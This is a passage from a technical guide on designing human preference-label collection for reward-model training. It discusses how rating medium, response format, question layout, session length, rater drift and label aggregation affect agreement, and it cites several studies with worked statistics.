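Winners were this unstable even though the averaged scores had an ICC of 0.74 or more, probably because the ICC covers all 200 replies and so includes differences between prompts. For example, if both replies to one prompt score about 85 and both replies to another score about 60, raters who reproduce this pattern will have a high ICC even if they can't agree on which reply in each pair is better. A developer who wants preference labels should therefore calculate the reliability of the difference between the two scores in a pair. Scores on the 30 prompts were also less reliable than scores on the full set, so winners may be somewhat more stable overall than the split halves suggest.

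The medium's effect varied between prompts by more than chance would explain, which is the better evidence that the medium matters. In the study's statistical model, switching from text to speech typically changed the gap between two replies by about 13 points.

Of the 40 prompts that made sense only after reading the previous turn of the conversation, 68% had different winners in the two media, compared with 35% of the self-contained prompts. Noise alone would push disagreement towards 50%, not beyond it. The excess could still be chance, especially as the researchers divided the prompts in several ways, but it is consistent with a real reversal of preference between the media on some of these prompts.

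Two media can therefore be equally reliable and still yield different labels. Collecting more labels in the wrong medium reduces random error but doesn't correct this difference.

The particular voice matters too. Raters scored a clip's content about 8 points higher for each standard deviation increase in perceived audio quality. In a follow-up, 10 of 22 raters gave nearly the same score to everything when they heard the earlier conversation in a single voice for both speakers, compared with 2 of 23 when each speaker had a separate voice. The researchers could not tell whether the single voice had bored raters or the difference came from an unlucky sample.

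Listeners also needed a smaller difference to prefer one reply over the other. When they chose one, their scores for the two replies differed by a median of 20 points, compared with 34 for readers. If a developer collected only scores and treated any gap below 20 points as a tie, nearly half of the listeners' preferences would become ties, but fewer of the readers' would, so the cut-off needs to be set separately for each medium.

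### Scoring answers or choosing between them

Developers often assume that people find it easier to choose between two replies than to score each one, and that choices are therefore more reliable. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) tested this with 720 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The raters were 33 students on a graduate computer science course, who had an hour of training but no definition of "quality". Each student scored single replies from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between the same replies in pairs or said they had no preference. Two students judged each item.

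To compare the formats, Dsouza and Kovatchev turned each student's two scores into a choice. They counted the reply with the higher score as the winner and equal scores as no preference.

| Who is compared | Same answer | Same answer, with half credit for a tie against a choice | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two students, both scoring | 54% | 70% | 0.38 |
| Two students, both choosing | 59% | 70% | 0.40 |
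| One student, scoring and choosing | 60% | 74% | 0.50 |

Choosing had no clear advantage over scoring. It produced more exact matches, but two students also preferred opposite replies more often (19%, against 14% for scores). The kappas treat a tie as the midpoint, and the half-credit figures are calculated from the agreement rates in the paper.

Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude from the last row that scoring and choosing may measure different things. They may be right, but the study can't establish this because no student did the same task twice. If the students had chosen twice, their two sets of choices might have matched no better than their scores and choices did, since people repeated only 68% of their choices in the small study of personalized chatbot answers.

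The study also found that the two formats produced disagreement on different items. The size of the disagreement between two students on an item in one format correlated at only 0.2 with its size in the other. But two people may agree by chance on an item that would divide a larger group, so the correlation would be low even if the same items were hard in both formats.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, found what looks like a much larger conflict. They hired 26 workers on Mechanical Turk. Thirteen rated single answers from 1 to 7, and the other 13 compared pairs of answers, with ties allowed. After the researchers combined the labels of three workers in each format, the two formats gave the same result on only 40.6% of 500 pairs.

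Most of these inconsistencies involved a tie. One format produced a tie and the other a winner in 45% of all pairs, while the two formats produced opposite winners in only 14.2%. Ties were more common with ratings (41%) than with direct comparisons (31%). This may be partly because the researchers rounded average ratings to whole numbers when they measured agreement, which turns small differences into ties.

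If a tie against a choice counts as half a match, labels from the two formats matched on 63% of pairs. On the same measure, one worker who compared pairs matched the combined label of three others 62.7% of the time. Combined labels should match each other more often than that because they contain less noise, so the format may have had some effect. But ordinary disagreement between workers could account for much of the 60%. Each format also used different workers.

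In one example from the study, workers who compared two answers found the first dull and preferred the second because it was dense with information. Workers who rated the answers separately marked the second down for being dense and for not following the instructions. Seeing an alternative may change which qualities people notice, although the two groups could also have differed in taste.

The format can also affect conclusions about a trained model. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, using labels from GPT-3.5 because they had too few human ones. Each reward model picked the best of 64 answers from the same chatbot, and people judged the chosen answers against those of a reference model. When people compared answers directly, the reward model trained on ratings raised the chatbot's win rate by 5.3 percentage points and the one trained on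 comparisons raised it by 11.2. When people rated the answers separately, the gains were 5.0 and 4.3 points, respectively.

A developer who evaluated the models only with direct comparisons would conclude that training on comparisons was clearly better, while one who used only ratings would see almost no difference. The test had 553 questions, so chance could explain part of the 6-point advantage. It is still worth evaluating a model in both formats before concluding that one kind of training label is better.

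### Degrees of preference

A developer can also ask how strongly a rater prefers one option over the other. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) had 20 people judge the same 600 pairs of computer-generated phone screens to train a model that predicts individual tastes. Raters chose the screen they preferred and said whether it was "better" or "much better" than the other. They could not declare a tie.

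All raters used the same four-point scale to choose between screens. Two raters gave the same one of the four answers 38.6% of the time (kappa 0.114). When the researchers ignored the difference between "better" and "much better" in those same answers, two raters chose the same screen 62.4% of the time (kappa 0.248). Because nobody was given only two options, the study can't show how often people would have agreed with that format, or whether graded scales make raters less reliable.

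Much of the fall in agreement comes from raters using the words differently. If two raters prefer the same screen every time, but one always says "better" and the other always says "much better", they agree on 100% of two-way answers and 0% of four-way answers. One of Peng and colleagues' raters used the "much better" options for 0.17% of pairs, and another used them for 93.67%. The ordered version of Krippendorff's alpha was 0.265 for the four-point scale, slightly above the two-way figure.

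Choices marked "much better" matched the majority's choice 77.7% of the time, compared with 66.9% for those marked "better". A developer could give strong preferences more weight in training, but should first account for how often each rater uses each degree of preference. Keeping only the "much better" labels would retain about 560 of the 600 labels from one of these raters and a single label from another, so the reward model would mostly learn the tastes of raters who often choose "much better". One solution is to rank each label's strength against the same rater's other labels, though this won't help with someone who gives nearly every pair the same degree.

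### Screen layout and question order

Raters often answer more than one question about an output, such as whether it is good and whether it is harmful. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested whether the arrangement of such questions affects the answers. Their participants classified single tweets as containing hate speech, offensive language, both or neither, rather than giving preference labels. The researchers randomly assigned 917 Prolific workers to five versions of the task. In each version, three people labelled each of the same 3,000 tweets.

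| Version | Arrangement of the questions | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B | Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C | Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D | Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E | Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

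Workers chose each category least often when both questions were on the same screen. They could tick both boxes, but some may have ticked one and moved on. Seeing the categories together may also have led workers to compare them and pick the better fit. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Kern and colleagues regret not including a version of A with the options in reverse order, which would have shown whether people favoured the first option.

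In versions D and E, workers applied each label less often when its question came second, after they had gone through up to 50 tweets. Fatigue could explain this, though the researchers did not test for it. The gap for hate speech was less than 2 points and deserves little weight, because fewer than 200 people labelled each version and they probably differed in what they considered hateful.

Kern and colleagues then trained a separate language model on the labels from each version and tested it on new tweets labelled in all five ways. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on tweets that had the label and on tweets that did not. Balanced accuracy ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. The model trained on version A was the worst at predicting offensive language, but no version was best overall. Models did no better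 on test labels from their own version than on labels from the others.

The layout therefore had a modest effect on accuracy, but it also affected what the models predicted. For offensive language, Krippendorff's alpha between the predictions of two models was 0.68 to 0.75 when one had trained on version A, and at least 0.86 when neither had. A developer who relied on version A would have built a model with a different threshold for what counts as offensive, and would not have detected the difference with test labels collected using the same layout.

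Preference labels might be affected in a similar way. If raters must say whether each reply is harmful just before they choose the better one, they may give harm more weight. Putting the overall choice first avoids this, but raters may then adjust their answers about harm to justify their choice. Kern and colleagues suggest using several layouts within one project, so that the labels don't all share the biases of one layout.

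The order of items can matter, as can the order of questions. In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a course for survey researchers, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) describe how a rater's judgement may move towards the previous item or away from it, as when a mediocre reply looks good after a run of bad ones. Paired choices should be less vulnerable than single scores, because both answers in a pair follow the same earlier items. Eckman and colleagues recommend giving each rater the items in a different random order.

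### What to settle before collection begins

The first decision is the medium, which should match how people will use the system. Speech costs more to judge than text. Broukhim and colleagues' raters took an average of 136 seconds per pair when listening and 79 seconds when reading, which at $12 an hour comes to about 45 cents and 26 cents. A developer with a large set of text labels could have listeners judge a few hundred of the same pairs before deciding whether to reuse the labels for a voice assistant. If the group of listeners picks the same winners as the readers about as often as two groups of readers agree with each other, the text labels may be good enough.

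Whether to allow ties depends partly on the training method. When Bansal and colleagues trained on comparisons, they discarded tied pairs because their method could not learn from ties, while Christiano and colleagues divided the label between the two options. Offering ties is useful even if the developer plans to discard them, because raters who can't tell two answers apart would otherwise have to guess. But some raters may choose a tie to avoid a difficult decision. Degrees of preference are worth collecting if each rater will label enough pairs to show how they use the scale. With only a few labels per rater, a simple choice with a tie option is easier to interpret.

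The order of the replies should be random whichever format the developer chooses. Raters in both media scored the second reply higher, by about 3 points out of 100. Random order stops this from favouring one system's outputs over another's, but it doesn't remove the error from individual labels. With one label per pair, some close calls will go to whichever reply came second. The developer should therefore record the order to estimate the effect and correct for it.

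Having raters score replies one at a time can help check whether they favour the first or second position when comparing pairs. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, students preferred the first reply in 43% of cases and the second in 37%. The first replies also received higher scores when students judged them one at a time, so students probably preferred them because they were better rather than because they came first.

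A developer who compares laboratory and online raters should keep the interface identical in both settings, including the response options, the order of questions and the rules for replaying audio. If the laboratory used a two-way choice and the platform a four-point scale, percentage agreement could fall from 62% to 39% even if both groups made the same judgements. Eckman and colleagues advise testing the interface on a few people first and documenting the instructions and response options. Screenshots of the final version would let another team reproduce the conditions or notice a difference the developer missed.

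## Deciding how much to ask of each rater

A developer can ask more of raters by giving them more options in each judgement, more judgements in a session, or longer outputs to compare. Extra options make raters less likely to agree by chance and allow one decision to produce several labels. Long sessions give raters practice but may also tire them. Long outputs give raters more evidence about which is better, but also contain more that a rater could miss.

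### Two options or four

In OpenAI's two early language-model projects, researchers agreed with each other on about 60% of four-way choices and 73% of two-way choices. Correcting for chance agreement of 25% and 50% makes the two results almost equal, with kappas of 0.47 and 0.46.

Suppose each rater judges some items carefully, always reaches the shared answer on those, and guesses evenly among the options on the rest. Kappa then equals the square of the share of items judged carefully. Under this assumption, raters in both projects would judge about 68% of items carefully, so the number of options would make no difference.

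The answer changes if we suppose that one of the four outputs is better than the other three, which are equally weak, and that raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula extended to several options. If two raters agree on 60% of four-way choices, each picks the best output 76% of the time. Each would pick it over any single rival 91% of the time, and the two would agree on 83% of those two-way choices, well above 73%. Raters make more errors in the four-way choice because they can mistakenly prefer any of three rivals. But if the developer drew pairs at random from the four outputs, half the pairs would contain two weak outputs, and average agreement would be only 66%.

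Chance correction therefore removes the effect of uniform guessing but doesn't make a four-way choice equivalent to a two-way one. The two projects also differed in many ways besides the number of options, and the second kappa has a standard error of about 0.08.

### Many pairs from one ranking

Picking the best of four outputs settles three pairs, since the winner beats each of the others, while ranking all four settles six. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to rank between four and nine outputs for each InstructGPT prompt. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking gave 6 to 36 preference labels. Ranking also saves reading. A rater who ranks nine outputs reads nine texts, but would be shown 72 if they judged the 36 pairs separately, since each output would appear eight times.

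The pairs taken from a ranking are not independent labels. If a rater ranks A above B and B above C, the ranking puts A above C even if the rater never compared those two. Four outputs form six pairs, which could be labeled in 64 ways if each were judged separately, but there are only 24 ways to rank four outputs. One misreading can also make several labels wrong. A rater who overlooks a serious error in one of nine outputs may rank that output too high, and that output appears in 8 of the 36 pairs.

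The size of the problem is easiest to calculate for two raters who each rank K items at random. On average, they will put half the pairs in the same order, but the variance of this share is (2K + 5)/9 times what it would be if the pairs were independent.

| Outputs ranked | Pairs | Possible rankings | Independent pairs that would be equally informative about agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 4.2 |
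| 6 | 15 | 720 | 7.9 |
| 9 | 36 | 362,880 | 14.1 |

The last column would change for raters who have real preferences, and it doesn't account for how one person's habits affect every prompt they see. InstructGPT's 33,000 training prompts would yield about 200,000 pairs with four outputs each and 1.2 million with nine, but in both cases the labels would come from 33,000 rankings by about 40 people.

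The best measure of agreement between two rankings is the share of pairs that both raters put in the same order. Requiring identical rankings is too strict, since a single swap between neighbours would count as complete disagreement. When calculating confidence intervals, the analyst should resample whole rankings, not single pairs. Rankings also can't record circular preferences, so the absence of circular preferences doesn't show that raters were consistent.

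### Comparing groups of outputs

Some interfaces get even more labels from one decision. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes one for judging videos of simulated robots. A chart clusters the clips by similar behaviour, and the user picks two groups and says which is closer to what they want. If the groups contain m and n clips, the software creates max(m, n) preference labels by pairing clips across the groups, so that every clip appears at least once. The researchers first tried all m × n pairs, but robots trained this way often settled into mediocre behaviour.

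In a small evaluation with experts, the group interface produced 86.7% more preference labels than the standard pairwise one, but a single judgement between two groups of eight clips counts as eight labels. If the user picks the wrong group, most of the eight will probably be wrong. Some labels will be wrong even if the user picks the right group. For example, if clip quality has a standard deviation of 1 within each group and the two averages differ by 1, the clip from the losing group will be better in about 24% of cross-group pairs. Users can reduce these errors by removing clips that don't belong in a group.

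Kompatscher and colleagues also ran simulations on six tasks, such as making a robot hop or run, in which a program with some random error stood in for the user. When the program chose the groups itself, group comparisons led to final scores 69% higher on a normalized scale than pairwise comparisons did (p = 0.009). When an algorithm chose the groups, the gain was 41% and not statistically significant. The number of labels also differed, averaging 400 for pairs, 690 for groups the program chose and 1,209 for groups the algorithm chose.

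The researchers then limited every method to the same number of labels. Groups chosen by the algorithm scored about 0 on average, compared with 0.58 for pairs (p = 0.035). Groups chosen by the simulated user scored 0.92, but their advantage over pairs was no longer significant (p = 0.078). A label from a group comparison therefore seems less useful than one from a direct comparison, unless the user chooses the groups well. Real users would probably choose less well than the simulated one, which selected groups by their true scores. A real user can only estimate those scores by watching the clips.

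### Practice and fatigue within a session

There is little direct evidence on how many preference labels a person can give before quality falls. *FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024, a different team from the one behind HREF) comes closest. In that study, 42 people with an average age of 23 compared videos of a robot arm moving a can from one table to another. Each person judged 105 different pairs and 10 repeats. Half of them, chosen at random, used a plain interface with two videos, and the other half used an assisted one.

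The assisted interface marked key moments, such as collisions, and showed how unusual each movement was. It also started with pairs of clearly different videos and added pairs of similar ones later. After each repeat, it either praised the participant for giving the same answer or suggested a break.

| | Plain interface | Assisted interface |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats with the same answer | 79% | 89% |
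| Average labelling time | 22.5 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Confidence in own labels, out of 7 | 4.81 | 5.29 |
| Boredom, out of 7 | 4.95 | 4.19 |

The difference in consistency was statistically significant (p = 0.0046), though the averages and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference from just above zero to about 20 points. The study can't show which feature helped. The two groups also saw different selections of pairs. The feedback could have raised consistency without improving judgement, because participants who realise the software is checking their answers may try to remember their earlier ones.

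Time per pair fell over the session in both groups. Lyu and colleagues interpret this as learning, which is plausible, but bored people also speed up. Comparing consistency early and late in the session would help distinguish the two. People who get faster have probably learned the task if they repeat their choices just as often, but are probably skimming if they repeat fewer. The reported consistency is an average over all ten repeats, so it can't show which happened.

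Even a breakdown by position would be hard to interpret, because the software chose each repeat at random from all the pairs a person had already judged. The original was about 8 pairs back on average at the first check, after 15 pairs, and more than 50 pairs back at the last. People would remember fewer of their earlier answers by the last check, so consistency could fall without any fatigue.

Ten repeats are also too few to identify careless individuals. If everyone had the same 79% chance of repeating a choice, scores based on ten repeats would still have a standard deviation of 13 points. The observed standard deviation was 15 points, so most of the variation between participants could be chance. Asking people how confident they are cannot replace repeats, because the two groups' confidence did not differ significantly despite the gap in consistency.

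An earlier stage of the study suggests that learning and fatigue can both start within a single short session. Twelve people judged 36 pairs each, which took about 15 minutes on average, and three of them said they felt bored and mentally exhausted. One participant at first thought it essential that the robot not knock the can over, because it might then fail to pick it up. Later in the session, after seeing the robot knock a can down and still grasp it, he gave collisions less weight, so his later labels followed a different standard from his early ones. Practice items that cover the full range of behaviour would let raters make such adjustments before their labels count.

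### Changes from one day to the next

Repeating items within a session can't show whether a rater's judgments change between sessions. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, provide an example from a related task. Two of the researchers read 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in research papers and marked each as annoying or legitimate, without knowing which papers the uses came from. They worked in two batches on different days. In each batch, 40 items from early in each person's queue reappeared later, unmarked as repeats.

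One annotator gave 61 of 80 repeated items the same label both times, and the other did so for 67 of 80. But the more consistent annotator called 5.6% of the uses in 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. The rate was flat within each batch, so gradual fatigue doesn't explain the increase. The repeats didn't reveal this change because each item and its repeat were in the same batch, where the annotator applied the same standard to both.

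The evidence for a lasting change in standard is weak. The trend across the whole task was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and the same annotator's rate for 2026 papers fell back to 5.0% in a later set of items. The other annotator's rate held at about 11.5% in both batches, then rose to 17.9% in the later set. The rise fits that annotator's report of growing more sensitive to the phrase, but the later set also contained text written entirely by language models, which may have affected how the annotator read the other items.

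The mix of items can change a rater's standard. Zamaraeva and colleagues kept some 2019 papers in the second batch, though these were less useful to them, because earlier research had found that how readily people apply a category depends on how common it is. In a preference project, a batch with unusually many harmful replies might change how harmful a reply must be before a rater rejects it. Keeping the mix similar from day to day makes changes in the raters easier to detect.

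Like the effects of item order, this drift should affect choices between two outputs less than labels for single items, but it would still change those choices whenever only one output contains the annoying feature.

### The rater-state hypothesis

Drift is most harmful to a reward model when many raters drift in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that this could happen to people who work for long periods under stress, for example because many of the prompts concern abuse or self-harm. Such raters might come to favour replies that offer immediate comfort and delay practical advice. In the example of the panicking presenter, they would increasingly choose the warmer reply, even if they would not choose it when rested.

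Suppose a fraction f of the labels come from raters in this state, and the state raises the chance of choosing the comforting reply by δ. If the chance is otherwise p₀, the share of labels that favour the comforting reply is

p₀ + fδ

With p₀ = 0.5, f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, the share rises from 50% to 53%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this adds 0.12 to the gap between the two replies' scores. Training can then amplify the difference. Developers usually penalise a model for moving away from its starting point. If the strength of that penalty is λ, the added 0.12 multiplies the ideal trained model's odds of giving the comforting reply instead of the other by e^(0.12/λ), which is 1.13 if λ is 1 but 3.3 if λ is 0.1. These values are illustrative. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not reduce the shift, because f and δ would stay the same.

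Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk don't claim to have observed this in preference raters. Their evidence that the work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where people see large volumes of disturbing material with little support. Some of the same companies and workers may also produce preference labels, but public sources rarely show how much the workforces overlap.

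The hypothesis would be more likely if raters' preferences drifted during sessions or over weeks, if the drift followed exposure to distressing prompts, and if it remained after accounting for changes in topic, model version and instructions. Raters who share working conditions should also drift together. The hypothesis would be less likely if preferences were stable after these adjustments, or if individual raters showed no drift within sessions.

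To look for drift within a session, an analyst needs to know who gave each label and in what order. Suppose comforting replies win 50% of comparisons in the morning and 56% in the evening. The same people may have changed during the day, or a second team with different tastes may have started at noon. The analyst can't tell which happened from timestamps alone, and rater identities without the order can show that raters differ but not that any of them changed.

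If a dataset has only timestamps, the analyst can still run a weaker check by looking at whether preferences shift over time on distressing topics but not on neutral ones, and whether sudden changes coincide with new instructions. Stable preferences would be evidence against a large shared shift, although opposite changes in different raters could cancel out. Even complete records would show only a correlation between distressing prompts and later preferences. A stronger test would randomly assign raters to distressing or neutral material and then give everyone the same final items. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest controlled studies of this kind but warn that they need ethical review because they could retraumatise participants.

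The paper makes another point that applies even if the hypothesis is wrong. When labels come in clusters that resemble each other, the effective number of independent labels is the total divided by

1 + (n − 1)ρ

where n is the number of labels in each cluster and ρ is the correlation within it. The authors apply this to raters who share working conditions, but it also applies to labels from one rater. Suppose a developer wants 10,000 labels to estimate how often people prefer warm replies, and ρ is 0.05. If 500 raters give 20 labels each, the data are worth about 5,100 independent labels. If 10 raters give 1,000 each, they are worth about 200.

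### Length, difficulty and closeness

Raters may disagree about two outputs because the outputs are equally good or because the difference between them is hard to find. Low agreement looks the same in both cases, but a better interface or more time can raise agreement only in the second.

In the robot study, one participant missed a small collision between the can and the table in a video lasting a few seconds. The assisted interface made such events easier to spot without changing the videos, and the group that used it was more consistent. This suggests that some of the inconsistency came from missed details rather than from videos that were almost equally good. The evidence is tentative because the interface also changed several other things.

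Longer outputs could raise or lower agreement. Imagine two research reports, one slightly better than the other in every passage. A rater's errors in judging the passages are independent, with a standard deviation four times the true difference.

| What the rater compares | Picks the better report | Agreement between two raters |
|---|---|---|
| One passage from each | 60% | 52% |
| Sixteen passages, reading all | 84% | 73% |
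| Sixteen passages, reading only four | 69% | 57% |

Longer outputs make it easier for careful raters to tell which is better, because small differences add up. Length helps much less if raters start to skim. If two outputs differ in only one passage, a rater who skips that passage can only guess.

To test whether raters disagree because answers are long or because they are close in quality, a developer can add one flaw to a copy of a good answer, varying the size of the flaw and the length of the answer independently. If raters catch a serious factual error in a 100-word answer but miss it in an 800-word one, length is the cause, and highlighting the passages that differ should help. If they disagree about a slightly awkward phrase at both lengths, the two versions are close in quality, and highlighting will make little difference. The serious error should make the whole answer wrong. A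 minor one matters less in a longer answer, so adding text would also bring the versions closer in quality.

The length of a text can also change which qualities matter. Zamaraeva and colleagues' two annotators found only 11.5% and 8.3% of the uses of "rather than" in 2026 papers annoying. But papers from that year used the phrase eight times on average, and the researchers estimated that 51% of papers contained at least one use that would annoy the first annotator, and 42% at least one that would annoy the second. They also found that raters in preference datasets favoured responses containing the phrase. They conjecture that a rater who sees one short response gives credit for an apparently careful distinction and never sees the repetition. If so, short items could produce high agreement on a habit that readers of longer texts dislike. A developer who trains a system to write reports should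 therefore have raters compare some complete reports, even if each judgement takes much longer.

### A pilot for setting session length

A developer can choose a session length by testing two candidates, such as 40 and 120 judgements, on the actual task.

1. Randomly assign raters from one pool to the two lengths, with the same pay per hour, instructions and practice items. Tell raters in advance how long the session will be, as in the real project.
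2. Give each rater the items in a different random order, so that hard items are not concentrated at one end of the session.
3. Plant three kinds of repeat in the long session. Eight items from the first 10 judgements return 20 places later, eight from around the 80th judgement also return 20 places later, and another eight from near the start return near the end. The short session needs only the first kind. Swap the positions of the two outputs each time, and don't tell raters whether their answers matched.
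4. Record the time each judgement takes, and note who leaves before the end.

Using the same interval for early and late repeats keeps the chance of remembering an answer about equal. If raters keep the same favourites and only their reliability changes, the three rates of self-agreement are related by

early against late = ½ + ½√[(2 × early − 1)(2 × late − 1)]

The table shows the results to expect for choices between two outputs, with equally difficult items.

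| Early repeats | Late repeats | Early against late | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80% | No change |
| 80% | 68% | 73% | Fatigue |
| 68% | 80% | 73% | Learning |
| 80% | 80% | 71% | Raters changed their favourite on 15% of items |

The last row should be read with caution, because people are more likely to forget an answer after 100 judgements than after 20. The random order provides a check that doesn't depend on memory. Each item comes early for some raters and late for others, so the share who choose a particular output should be the same in both groups. If raters who see items late choose the shorter answer more often, for instance, their standard has probably changed.

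About 290 repeats at each position give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in self-agreement from 80% to 70%, if the repeats are independent. At eight per person, that takes 36 raters in the long session, and somewhat more if raters differ a lot in how quickly they tire. Detecting a fall to 75% would take about 1,100 repeats, or nearly 140 raters. The developer should also compare how often two raters agree on items they both saw early with how often they agree on items they both saw late.

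Some raters will leave the long session early, and those who stay may be the most careful. Agreement late in the session could then look high only because the others have left. Comparing early and late answers from the same people avoids this problem, but the developer still has to count the dropouts as a drawback of long sessions. Comparing the first 40 judgements in the two groups is also useful, because people who expect a long session may hurry from the start.

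If the last third of the long session is worse than the short session by more than the developer's chosen margin, the developer can shorten the long session or test a break in the middle. Otherwise, the long session is the better choice because raters spend less of their paid time on instructions and practice. For projects that last several days, the developer should also repeat a few dozen items from the first day on later days, mixed in with new ones, to detect changes that repeating items within a single session would miss.

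## Turning labels that disagree into reward-model training data

Some labels will conflict however well a developer runs a project. The developer can train on all of them, combine them into one label per item, or leave some out. The best choice depends on why the raters disagreed. Random errors shrink the score differences that a reward model learns, whereas a systematic difference between two collection modes can change which output gets the higher score. Most of the evidence below comes from preference labels, but some comes from harm ratings, a related task.

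### Random errors and systematic differences

Suppose the true score gap between two outputs is 2.0. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 88% of error-free labels favour the better output. If 10% of the labels, chosen at random, record the wrong answer, that share falls to 80%, and a reward model fitted to it learns a gap of about 1.4. In general, if a fraction ε of labels is reversed at random, a true share p becomes

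p′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

As long as ε is below 50%, p′ is above 50% whenever p is, so the better output still scores higher.

| True gap | Labels favouring the better output, without errors | With 10% reversed | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 60% | 0.4 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 68% | 0.8 |
| 2.0 | 88% | 80% | 1.4 |
| 4.0 | 98% | 89% | 2.0 |

These labeling errors shrink the largest gaps between scores the most. A flaw that should lower an answer's score by 4 points should count four times as much as one that should lower it by 1 point, but with these errors it counts only about 2.6 times as much. A system trained on the scores would avoid the serious flaw less strongly than it should. Developers who know the error rate can build it into the formula, as Christiano and colleagues did when they assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. Since random answers are right half the time,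 this is equivalent to reversing 5% of labels.

Errors also make each label less informative. If people lean slightly towards one kind of answer, reversing 10% of labels reduces the lean in the labels by a fifth, so a developer needs about 1.6 times as many labels to detect it.

Suppose that 60% of readers prefer one output, but only 35% of listeners do. If each group supplies half the labels, 47.5% of the labels favour that output, so it narrowly loses. It would win if readers supplied more than 60% of the labels. A developer who recruits extra listeners could therefore reverse the ranking even if no rater changes their mind.

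Random error can pull a majority towards 50% but not past it. If 55% of listeners had preferred the output, compared with 60% of readers, carelessness could explain the difference. It can't explain a figure of 35% among listeners, provided the developer randomised the order of the outputs. However, the developer needs about 60 labels in each mode to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 60% versus 35% on a single item, and so usually has to look for a pattern across many items.

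If preferences differ between reading and listening, the developer can weight the labels to match how people will use the system. In this example, if 80% of users read and 20% listen, the answer readers prefer gets 55% of the weighted labels. Alternatively, the developer can give the reward model the mode as an input, so that it can learn a different score for each mode. The system could then show one answer to readers and speak the other to listeners.

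### Majority labels

Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison of Reddit summaries, but 10–20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, which let them test how much voting helps. On comparisons with enough labels, using the most common answer of three raters instead of a single rater's answer raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

A simple model predicts a gain of about this size. Raters also agreed with each other 72% of the time, so if all items are equally hard, each rater picks the better summary with probability 0.83. A majority vote of three raters would pick it 92% of the time. If researchers are right as often as individual raters, they should agree with the majority on 0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17, or about 78%, of items. On these assumptions, voting cuts the error rate from 17% to 8%, but agreement with the researchers rises by only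 6 points because they make mistakes too.

The improvement shows that many comparisons had a more popular answer, since voting would have made no difference if every disagreement had been a toss-up. But the minority were not necessarily mistaken, because voting also raises agreement when people's tastes differ and most researchers share the majority's taste.

Majority labels also discard the vote count, which exaggerates preferences on contested items. If 60% of people prefer an answer, the correct score gap is 0.41. The majority of three raters favours that answer 65% of the time, which gives a gap of 0.61. With 51 raters, the majority favours it 93% of the time, and the gap grows to about 2.5. To avoid this, the developer can train on every vote. If an item has two votes for A and one for B, the penalty for A then gets twice the weight of the penalty for B. Majority labels are more suitable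 when there is a right answer, such as whether a summary contains a false statement.

### More raters or more items

With a fixed budget, each extra label on an old item means one fewer new item. To compare the two options, suppose the developer wants to learn a small overall preference, such as a lean towards warm replies. If each label is right with probability p, the lean in the labels is 2p − 1 times its true size, so each label gives about (2p − 1)² as much information as an error-free label.

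| Use of 30,000 labels | Items | Chance that the final label is right | Equivalent error-free labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per item | 30,000 | 83% | 13,200 |
| Majority of three | 10,000 | 92% | 7,200 |

Labelling more items once is clearly better here than labelling fewer items three times. Three labels per item would be better only if preparing a new item cost more than about twice as much as a label. That could happen when specialists write the prompts, but it is unlikely when a chatbot produces the outputs automatically. Stiennon and colleagues also chose single labels, to get through as many comparisons as possible. A developer still needs several labels on some items to measure agreement.

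*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) studies how to choose which pairs of outputs to compare. When labels were almost unlimited, the Borda–Copeland method ranked outputs better than random pairing did. When labels were scarce, the paper's own method, Swiss InfoGain, got more information from each one. The choice of pairs therefore also matters once a developer has decided to spend money on new items.

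*Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compares human preference labels with synthetic labels from AI models at the same cost. The synthetic labels produced good results for a small fraction of the money, but the gains soon levelled off. Human labels needed more than ten times the budget to match them on helpfulness, and did not match them on summarisation at any budget tested. Mixing the two did not combine their strengths. The quality of human labels varied widely between sources, so a developer should check a source's label quality before deciding how many labels to buy from it.

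### Selecting pairs by agreement

Metcalf and colleagues used the simulated figures described earlier to test whether training only on pairs that raters agree about is a good way to remove errors. They labelled each pair of clips with the majority answer of its 50 online raters.

The selection test used the first round, when the figures were still moving almost at random and kappa was only about 0.1. Most raters answered "cannot tell" for 27 of the 200 pairs, leaving 173. The researchers trained reward models on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest, and random sets of 100. They then trained the figures with these reward models for 20,000 steps and compared them with figures trained on the simulator's own scoring formula. A score of 1 means the two did equally well.

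| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

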